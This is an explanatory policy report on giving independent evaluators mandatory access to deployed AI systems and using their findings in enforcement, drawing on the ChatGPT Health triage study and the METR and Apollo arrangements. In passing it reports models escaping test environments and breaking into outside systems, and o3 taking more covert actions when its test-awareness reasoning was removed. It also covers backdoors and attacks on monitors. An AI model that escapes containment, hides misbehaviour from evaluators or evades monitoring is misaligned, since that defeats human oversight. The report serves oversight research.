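# Mandatory access for independent evaluators of deployed AI systems, and the use of their findings in enforcement

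## What is being proposed, and what does a newcomer need to know first?

Companies that build and sell AI systems mostly decide for themselves which outsiders may test those systems, how deeply, and what the testers may publish. Mandatory access for independent evaluators is a regulatory proposal that would take part of that decision away from them. Companies would have to give independent evaluators, meaning people or bodies outside the company with no stake in the result, reasonable access to their AI systems. The evaluators' findings would also have legal effect when a regulator opens a proceeding or brings an enforcement action. This legal effect, called recognition, can be as weak as a duty to read the finding or as strong as binding force.

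People who accept one claim often assume that they have accepted both. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice shows why they have not.

In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives health guidance to the public. Researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York then tested it. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) calls this the first independent safety evaluation of the tool. Clinicians wrote 60 case descriptions from 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers gave each one to the chatbot under 16 different conditions, which produced 960 answers. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) reports that the chatbot's advice was not urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. It handled cases of stroke and anaphylaxis correctly, but for diabetic ketoacidosis and impending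 respiratory failure it advised seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

A legislator can think that OpenAI should have to show these researchers more, such as the instructions and filters behind the product, and still want regulators to leave the 52% failure rate out of any case against the company. The researchers tested the product on sixty written cases, not real patients, and a failure rate does not by itself show which legal duty the company broke. OpenAI says the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare Brew, 2026), and testing cannot settle whether that is a good defence.

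A colleague might disagree and argue that the regulator has to deal with the 52% figure, but that nobody should force OpenAI to give outsiders access. A test of this kind needs little more than an account and good questions, and forced access creates risks to trade secrets and patients' privacy.

Either claim on its own leaves a gap. With access alone, evaluators can report a problem and the company could simply ignore it, as Raji, Xu and colleagues warn in *Outsider Oversight* (2022). By September 2026, several large AI companies had promised outside evaluators access to their operations, and the think tank Brookings had raised the problem in the title of *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). With recognition alone, the regulator learns only what can be seen from outside the company. The Mount Sinai researchers found, for instance, that messages offering crisis help appeared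 more often when a suicidal patient described no specific method than when the patient did, which is roughly the reverse of what should happen. An outsider can observe that pattern, but finding out why it happens, whether the company knew and how many real users it affected requires the company's own records.

Some events leave no trace outside the company. Holz's *Who checks what AI can do*, published in *Science*, discusses recent disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz credits the companies for reporting this, but adds that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

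### The terms

A *model* is the trained network. A *deployed AI system* is the product people use, which combines a model with instructions, filters, tools and an interface. ChatGPT Health is a deployed system, and OpenAI could replace the model inside it without changing the product's name.

The *developer* trains or builds the AI, and the *deployer* puts it to use in a product or a decision. OpenAI is both in this case. If a hospital group licensed the same model, wrote its own instructions and put it on its website, the hospital group would be the deployer. The difference matters for deciding whom a duty should bind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed scheme for outside audits but leaves out companies that only deploy what others have built, because developers control the system's basic behaviour. Starting with developers is sensible for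 catastrophic risks, but it would miss a bad instruction that the hospital wrote, and Brundage and colleagues themselves call for separate checks on particular high-risk uses. Most recent laws likewise focus on *frontier developers*, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models.

*Evaluation* here means testing what an AI system does or can do. A *compliance audit* checks whether a company did what a rule, or its own published policy, requires. Mount Sinai's researchers ran an evaluation. A compliance auditor would have asked OpenAI for records showing that it carried out the safety tests it had promised. If OpenAI had not promised to test for ketoacidosis, it could have passed the audit while its chatbot kept telling people with that condition to wait a day. Brundage and colleagues recognize this weakness. If a company claims only that it "thought about safety" before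 release, they say, confirming the claim is of very little use. They want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well.

The literature uses these terms inconsistently, especially "third-party audit". Raji and colleagues describe a convention in which the term includes audits by an ostensibly independent organisation that the company itself hires. For example, Facebook commissioned a non-profit in 2018 to assess its effect on human rights in Myanmar. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024), a paper on European audit law, uses the term only for organisations with no contractual relationship to the developer, which would exclude the Facebook assessment. In a bill, the clause on who hires the auditor should show which meaning applies.

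### Why a test before release does not settle the matter

Much outside testing takes place before release. Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Fixing a fault in a model also removes it from every product built on that model. But nobody can tell from such a test how a product will behave six months later.

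The deployer's choices change the answers even when the model stays the same. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* shows that asking a model the same question several times and keeping the least urgent reply made it much better at recognising people who could safely stay at home, though slightly less accurate on the other cases. A deployer could add or remove that step at any time, and a test of the model alone would show no difference.

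Versions also differ. In the same comparison, only two models, o4-mini and o4-mini-high, did better than laypeople on non-emergency cases, and even they recognised only half of the people who needed no care. The study found that ChatGPT models may be good at identifying emergencies, whereas ChatGPT Health failed on about half of them in another test. The two tests differ in design, so their numbers can't be compared directly, but a regulator who had read only the study of the models could easily have misjudged the product.

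Brundage and colleagues write that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies update the model and the software around it and users change their habits. They propose attaching conditions to each finding and letting it lapse when those conditions no longer hold.

Real use also involves circumstances that test designers leave out. When the Mount Sinai researchers added a friend or relative who played down the symptoms, the chatbot's advice in borderline cases shifted, mostly towards less urgent care. The odds of a shift were nearly 12 times as high (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), so the effect is large but its exact size is very uncertain. Test cases without a friend or relative would have missed this effect. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) argue that static benchmarks, internal demonstrations and short trials reveal little about real-world performance,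 and that evaluation should continue after launch. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) had already concluded that evaluations need to be combined with other tools, including incident reports and monitoring of products on the market.

Tools widen the gap. A system that can browse, buy or run code over several hours can go wrong in many more ways than one that answers a question. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI*, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) judge many existing evaluation practices a poor fit for such systems. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use and change their behaviour, for example by acting more safely during the test. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates models, warns that a system capable of deception could look harmless in an evaluation and behave differently afterwards. It concludes that outside evaluators need deeper access.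 Apollo has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the problem exists regardless.

### Three kinds of outside evaluator, and the government's own

*Invited* evaluators work by agreement with the company. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says developers want them because they use different methods, which helps test whether a safety conclusion holds up, and because they supply expertise or extra staff when the company's own team runs short. According to Brundage and colleagues, the agreements are one-off contracts that the public rarely sees, and developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that invited evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time.

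*Mandated* evaluators get access because a law requires it, but the arrangements vary widely. A law may order a company to undergo regular audits, which the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares to the audits of listed companies' accounts. The company cannot refuse such an audit, but it may still choose and pay the auditor. Some US laws and bills give the work to an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body that the government licenses or designates. A law may also order a company to give access to qualified researchers whom it has neither chosen nor paid, as the European Union does for data from large online platforms. Only this last arrangement gives outsiders a right of access. None of these arrangements settles what counts as "reasonable" access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, for example,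 calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, does not specify what that means.

*Uninvited* evaluators are academics, journalists and civil-society groups who use the product as the public does and record what happens. Raji and colleagues credit them with some of the most striking discoveries of algorithmic bias, and with the lawsuits, congressional hearings and product recalls that followed. They also report that the US standards agency NIST regularly tested commercial face recognition for years without measuring how error rates varied between demographic groups. NIST measured this only after the Algorithmic Justice League's *Gender Shades* audit, and found that systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men.

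A company can close the account of an evaluator it did not invite. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, which draws on a review of seven large AI companies' policies, describes restricted accounts and blocked requests as barriers to this work. Some people therefore call for a *safe harbour*, a promise or rule that protects testers from legal action or account bans if they keep to stated conditions.

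Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, and a right for them to test AI systems would not give anyone else that right. Brundage and colleagues argue against leaving the job to government because private auditors can pay higher salaries and expand faster, and because spreading the authority makes politically motivated investigations less likely. Those are fair points, but several of the people making them work for organisations that would do the auditing, and a private auditor who depends on fees from the audited company has a conflict of interest that a civil servant does not.

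### Where the idea came from

People were calling for outside audits of AI before chatbots were widely used. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed a field that already tested everything from hiring software to face recognition. It opens by quoting Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, who said, "AI auditing isn't really a thing at this point". Another 2022 paper, by Raji and colleagues, discussed both parts of today's proposal, which are access for outside evaluators and the use of their findings. They criticised lawmakers for relying on internal audits, which companies commission, pay for and control. They compared audit systems in finance, health, transport and other fields, and found that all of them gave auditors some way to get confidential information, while outsiders who examined AI had struggled to get any. They also treated what happens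 after an audit as something to design in advance.

The companies first responded collectively in July 2023, with voluntary commitments to the White House. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the seven signatories as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains the text, which commits them to internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, and public reports on new models. Where the commitments mention particular models, they cover only models more powerful than any then on the market. They gave outsiders no rights. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies intended them to last until regulation covered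 the same issues.

In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report that sets out a role for government in giving evaluators access to AI systems (*Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation*, 2024). Commenters had told the agency that lack of access was one of the main barriers to holding AI companies to account. The amount of access needed depends on the question. Inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether a system discriminates, according to NTIA's *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), but commenters thought that judging the damage a malicious user could do may take far more. NTIA also named three risks of giving access: legal liability for the researchers, exposure of trade secrets and safeguards, and exposure of personal data. It wanted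 someone to vet researchers before they saw sensitive components.

NTIA favoured legal requirements for evaluations "where warranted", as a check on false claims and risky AI. Its *Required Evaluations* (2024) also records the opposition. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments should be enough for matters such as testing before release. Business groups objected that standards were missing and that audits would cost too much, with the US Chamber of Commerce estimating hundreds of thousands of dollars. The cost objection has some force for small deployers but hardly any for frontier developers. The objection about standards has held up better. Two and a half years later, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) still called it notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend.

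NTIA's report was not binding, but Illinois later enacted a law that requires annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, as Edinger describes in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* (2026). The governor signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Other proposals under discussion by September included a single national testing body, government approval before release, and evaluators who work inside the companies, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*.

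## How do evaluators get access today, and where does it fall short?

Evaluators need the developer's agreement to get more access to a frontier model than paying customers have. Until recently, these agreements usually covered a test of the finished model shortly before its release.

METR, a donation-funded non-profit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, has done much of this work. It says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have piloted risk assessments with it and given it access and tokens, the units in which companies measure model use. When METR tested OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, it cautioned that its results were based on little time and limited information about the model. A rushed evaluator tends to underestimate a model, because getting its best performance takes repeated attempts with different prompts and tools. Charnock and colleagues also warn that limited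 time and information make evaluations less rigorous and their conclusions less certain.

More time would have helped with o3, but in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that a test of the finished model comes too late, however long it lasts. A company may use a model internally long before releasing it, and some of the most severe risks may arise then. The risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where the model runs. Apollo cites the July 2026 incident, later investigated by METR, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

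Some evaluators have begun to examine the companies as well as the models. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. In October, METR published the results of a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, conducted with a Redwood Research employee. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by prompting a chatbot.

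### The agreements with the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, also gets access by agreement. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it assess their models' capabilities and help improve their security before release, according to Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements.

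The agreements give the government access to unreleased models but don't entitle the public to the results. Signing is voluntary, so a company can also decline to renew. The terms change with politics too. Claims Journal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to fit the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan. A later administration could drop a whole subject from the testing without anyone breaking an agreement.

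### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators, who would work inside the companies with roughly the same privileges as employees. Both companies were under public and political pressure after a series of incidents with AI agents. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later.

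In private, however, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets, two people familiar with the negotiations told Reuters. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) also describes measures that the parties discussed to stop leaks to rivals. Company employees might watch the evaluators at work, and an evaluator embedded at one company might have to stay away from the others during that time. These are anonymous accounts of talks that were changing quickly, so they are better evidence of what the companies wanted than of what they got. Another Reuters source, who knew about earlier dealings, described a problem that negotiation will not remove: the information a company regards as its crucial intellectual property can be the same information an evaluator needs to judge the risk.

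Two days after that story, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. The company said it was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

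The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026) quotes the publication terms in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted information. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in the largest banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot dismiss its examiners.

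OpenAI's version came a month later and is narrower. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors, each with a set task:

- Apollo Research has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice, under what Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "scoped rules of access".
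- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run.
- Transluce has six weeks on site to judge whether OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating), as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
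- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. It will also publish some findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the conditions of Apollo's access to OpenAI. Assessors see "some of the same internal resources" that OpenAI's researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may not publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo cannot publish this until it finds the logs or OpenAI confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal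 limits its conclusions.

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to do this voluntarily, but concludes that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. The limits may already be having an effect. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that Apollo said OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, and that researchers warned Apollo might be unable to reach a definitive finding. The public knows about this because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work.

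### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest example so far of what deep voluntary access produces. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR put the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time researchers into the company for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. The researchers held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens.

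METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence is public. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, scores since October 2025 have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That estimate is sensitive to method, as Bot Mutiny also reports. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, so a reader who had only the index could reasonably doubt METR's conclusion.

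METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. But METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said that it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a serious reason, because a public account of how to speed up AI research would help spread the risk METR was measuring. But outsiders cannot repeat the analysis without seeing its main evidence, so they have to trust METR's judgment. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another competent evaluator might have read it differently. In October,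 Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, had made a related point about the embedding arrangement, saying that repeatable tests and evaluators' expertise matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The redaction right in this assessment was also much wider than the categories Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. METR began the work in August, so older terms may have applied. The difference still shows how much the scope of redaction depends on the wording of a private agreement.

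Even so, METR found something that the public could not have. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR could read and in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed its own early-warning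 threshold.

### The case for leaving access voluntary

Anthropic gave METR inside access in August 2026 without any law requiring it. Illinois will not require audits of the largest frontier developers until 1 January 2028, as MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes, and those will be audits of compliance. Under a voluntary agreement, companies and evaluators can start within weeks and change the terms if the first attempt goes badly.

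They can also go deeper than a statute is likely to. A law can compel a company to hand over documents, but it can hardly make engineers speak candidly about what worries them. If every interview might end up in an enforcement file, the company's lawyers will want to sit in. Anthropic has also kept working with an evaluator that criticised it. In a review published in May 2026, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey whose sample size, questions and framing made it weak evidence about risk. Three months later, people from METR were working inside Anthropic. One case proves little about the industry, but it is some evidence that invited evaluators can criticise the companies that invite them.

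The risk of leaks is real, so a company may reasonably want to choose who holds its secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its public-facing systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing", at least for the risk of losing control of AI. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If a legislature ordered auditors to certify such safety today, the certificates would probably mean little. But the lack of settled methods is also a reason for companies to share their evidence, because other researchers need to see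 it in order to argue about it and develop standards. Under voluntary access, much of that evidence has so far stayed private.

### The case for a duty

These merits depend on the company wanting scrutiny. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes independent evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of valuable companies. The companies also largely control who pays and how people interpret the results. Kalkar and colleagues work for organisations in the evaluation field and would gain if it grew, but the agreements of autumn 2026 support their description. OpenAI picked its four assessors and agreed with each what to study. METR can follow its own priorities only within one training run.

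How an agreement ends matters as much as what it covers. A company that dislikes a report can let a six-week or four-month pilot expire and invite another evaluator next time, without breaking a contract. Anthropic did not do this to METR after the critical review in May, and there may never be a clear case of it. But an evaluator who hopes to be invited back has a reason to soften its wording, and readers cannot tell whether it did. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reports for the US broadcaster NPR that there are many questions about the field's independence and the state of its science.

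Voluntary agreements also don't normally oblige the company to act on what the evaluator finds. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if their findings carry little weight in decisions about development. When METR judged that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold, about as serious a finding as an evaluator can make, METR could only publish that view.

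A legal duty could change who decides what is redacted. It would not have eliminated the November redactions, since almost any legislature would protect trade secrets, and some of what Anthropic removed probably deserves protection. Under the present agreements, METR can complain that a redaction was unjustified, but the text stays redacted. A regulator with the power to read the full version could decide whether the company had removed too much, and could use the evidence without publishing it. This seems a stronger argument for a mandate than the hope of more access, because METR's team at Anthropic already had a great deal of access but no authority over what happened next.

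### Most deployed products remain outside

These arrangements all focus on frontier models, and mostly on how they behave before release or inside the company. OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. None of the four deals with medical advice, so they would not have helped the Mount Sinai researchers find out why ChatGPT Health offered crisis messages in the wrong cases.

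Companies that build products on someone else's model also struggle to test them. They need tests in the setting where people will use the product, but Kalkar and colleagues note that these companies rarely have the information from the developer that such tests require. The same model may draft emails in one office and screen job applicants in another, and perhaps only the screening needs an independent check. A rejected applicant would learn very little from an assessment of the model's training run. An outsider who wants to investigate the screening tool usually has to start with an ordinary customer account, if the vendor sells one, and the terms of service may forbid the test.

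## What does an evaluator need to see, and how can it be shown safely?

An outsider with an ordinary customer account can type something into a system and read what comes back. The main technical dispute about access is how much an evaluator can learn this way. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that evaluators who can only send queries will miss serious faults and often can't explain the ones they find. They argued that evaluators also need to look inside the model and to have "outside-the-box" access to the documents, code, data and internal test results that surround it.

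One kind of access does not give an evaluator the others. An evaluator with a complete copy of a model might still not know what instructions a hospital group had written for it.

### Queries

With black-box access, an evaluator can test whether a screening tool gives different scores to CVs that differ only in the name, by sending many such pairs and comparing the results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat this access as the minimum for any audit because the results come from the system under examination. Training data and design documents can't replace it, since the same data or method can produce models that behave quite differently. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and full access to crash-testing the car and also inspecting every part. Queries also reveal little of the company's technology, and the same test works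 on many products.

An evaluator with only black-box access can't rule out a backdoor, a behaviour that someone has planted in the model and that only a particular input triggers, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. According to *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with sabotaged models, methods that examine a model's internals can often detect backdoors that queries miss. Casper and colleagues point out that when a chatbot refuses a dangerous request, the evaluator also can't tell whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it, which matters if somebody later changes the filter.

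mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by someone who audits algorithms for a living, goes through the five limitations that Casper and colleagues list and rejects every one as an objection. An auditor's job, on this view, is to decide whether a system is harming people. Finding the faulty component is a job for engineers, and an auditor who earned money by fixing faults would have a reason to look for fixable ones. For discrimination this is largely convincing. A regulator who finds that a tool consistently underrates how ill Black patients are doesn't need to know which calculation did it.

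But the method in the post also uses all the available historical data on how a system treated real people, which companies hand over or regulators insist on getting. A customer account does not provide these data. The post is therefore a good argument for giving evaluators records as well as query access. New York City's rules for auditing hiring tools also start from records of real use. As Cen and Alur explain, auditors there may use made-up test data only when the historical data are insufficient for a statistically significant result. However, historical data can't help with a harm that has not happened yet, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon.

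### Partial access

To find out how dangerous a model would be if someone bypassed its safeguards, an evaluator needs more access than the public product provides, but less than full access to the model.

The most direct way to find out what a model can do is to test a version without safety training or filters, since the ordinary version may refuse tasks it is able to perform. Fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a small set of examples, can also reveal such abilities. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures. If customers can fine-tune a product, the evaluator needs to do so too.

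The reasoning that a model writes out before it answers helps an evaluator distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is declining to. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who can see output probabilities, the model's odds for each possible next word, needs fewer attempts to estimate reliably how often a rare answer occurs. Output probabilities can also reveal confidential details of a model's design. Researchers have used them to work out the dimensions of a commercial model's internal layers.

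None of this shows whether a model has recognised a test without writing so in its reasoning.

### Inside the model

White-box access gives the evaluator the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and its activations, which are the values it computes while producing an answer. With these, an algorithm can calculate which change to an input would push the model furthest towards a bad answer, instead of guessing. Casper and colleagues point out that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running this calculation on a freely available model and trying the resulting inputs on the closed ones.

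White-box access can also provide evidence that a fault is absent. Suppose an evaluator worries that a chatbot tailors its answers to the user's politics. The evaluator can query the chatbot to look for examples, but failing to find any doesn't show that there are none. It would be stronger evidence if a program couldn't determine from the chatbot's activations whether the user had claimed to be conservative or liberal. Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect.

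Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that tests for deception now require white-box access. Apollo and OpenAI edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed passages in which the model speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Reading the reasoning does not reveal every case in which a model suspects a test. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote 0.8% of the time that it might be in a test, but probes of its activations found unwritten signs of this suspicion 6.5% of the time.

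The o3 result shows that the problem is real. Ordinary tests, which left the model's reasoning alone, still caught the covert behaviour but understated it by nearly half. Apollo's argument concerns the risk of losing control of AI, so it doesn't follow that someone testing a CV screener needs access to the model's activations.

Apollo's most useful proposal is to give outside evaluators access equivalent to what the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative works as well. This parity rule would keep up with changes in the company's own testing, whereas a list of techniques written into law in 2026 would soon be out of date. The rule would not help with a company that barely tests its systems.

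White-box access doesn't show evaluators what happened to users or whether the company knew of a fault. Charnock and colleagues also reported in January 2026 that external evaluators had not yet tried it on closed models. Goodfire's assignment at OpenAI, announced in November, would be an early example of outsiders doing so.

### Documents, staff and records

An evaluator needs access to a company's internal documents and staff to find out what the company knew and when. Cen and Alur give the example of Facebook's news feed, which from about 2017 weighted an emoji reaction five times as heavily as a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists found that posts attracting angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Facebook did not detect the problem until 2019, and the public learned of it from a whistleblower in 2021. An auditor who had read the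 ranking formula in 2017 could have asked the company to justify it.

The same auditor could not have used the formula to work out what a particular user would see. Documents also describe what a company meant to do, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff in several departments and compare their answers with the written policy. If a company withholds something without adequate justification, they say, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do.

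*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that most outside evaluations have not included the developer's live internal systems.

### The Access Levels

Charnock and colleagues combine these kinds of access into three Access Levels for testing the dangerous capabilities of frontier models. Each level includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
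| Model | Queries before release; versions from different stages of training; versions without safety training; written reasoning; filters that the evaluator can switch off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data; output probabilities; control over how the model picks words; the filters' responses | Activations and gradients; fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
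| Training data | Excluded sources; topics with dangerous uses; areas covered in safety training | Nothing further | Detailed contents and selection methods |
| Deployment | System instructions; the model's tools and permissions | Settings for tools, data connections and output | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Company's own tests | Brief statements about results, including conflicting ones | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
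| Safeguards | A list, with filter designs and performance figures | Nothing further | Filter thresholds; safety training data; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest AL1 for a minor update or a low-risk model, AL2 for a significant jump in capability, and AL3 when the decision to release depends on the result. They also match the levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice ("best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods), though they accept that the code can be read in other ways. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier companies today.

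In practice, evaluators have had less time than even AL1 provides. Apollo and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A short schedule also makes other kinds of access less useful, because evaluators can't use documents they have no time to read. Access to output probabilities can partly make up for the lack of time. Documents can't replace white-box access, because a backdoor may stay hidden from an evaluator who has the full training data but can only query the model.

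The levels in the table don't have settled definitions. Charnock and colleagues count written reasoning and unguarded versions as black-box access, because the evaluator still only sends inputs and reads outputs. A later paper from the British defence think tank RUSI adopts their three levels but puts raw reasoning and system instructions in the second. A law that required "AL1 access" could therefore let a company withhold its system instructions. It would be safer for the law to list the items an evaluator must be given.

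### How sure can a reader be?

Access Levels describe what an evaluator receives, while Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels describe how confident a reader can be in the conclusion. AI Assurance Levels apply to a whole company as well as its models.

At AAL-1, an auditor spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, querying several versions of the model and conducting some interviews. The auditor can find glaring failures but takes most of what the company says on trust. The auditor might conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, the work takes months and covers internal logs, records of past incidents and interviews across the company. Auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they are examining is the one on the market. They can detect sloppiness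 and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a determined fraud.

AAL-3 involves several years of continuous oversight, white-box access to every model and the authority to look into anything. The funding must come from someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 assumes that the company may be actively cheating. Several independent teams inspect hardware and make unannounced visits, much as treaty inspectors might.

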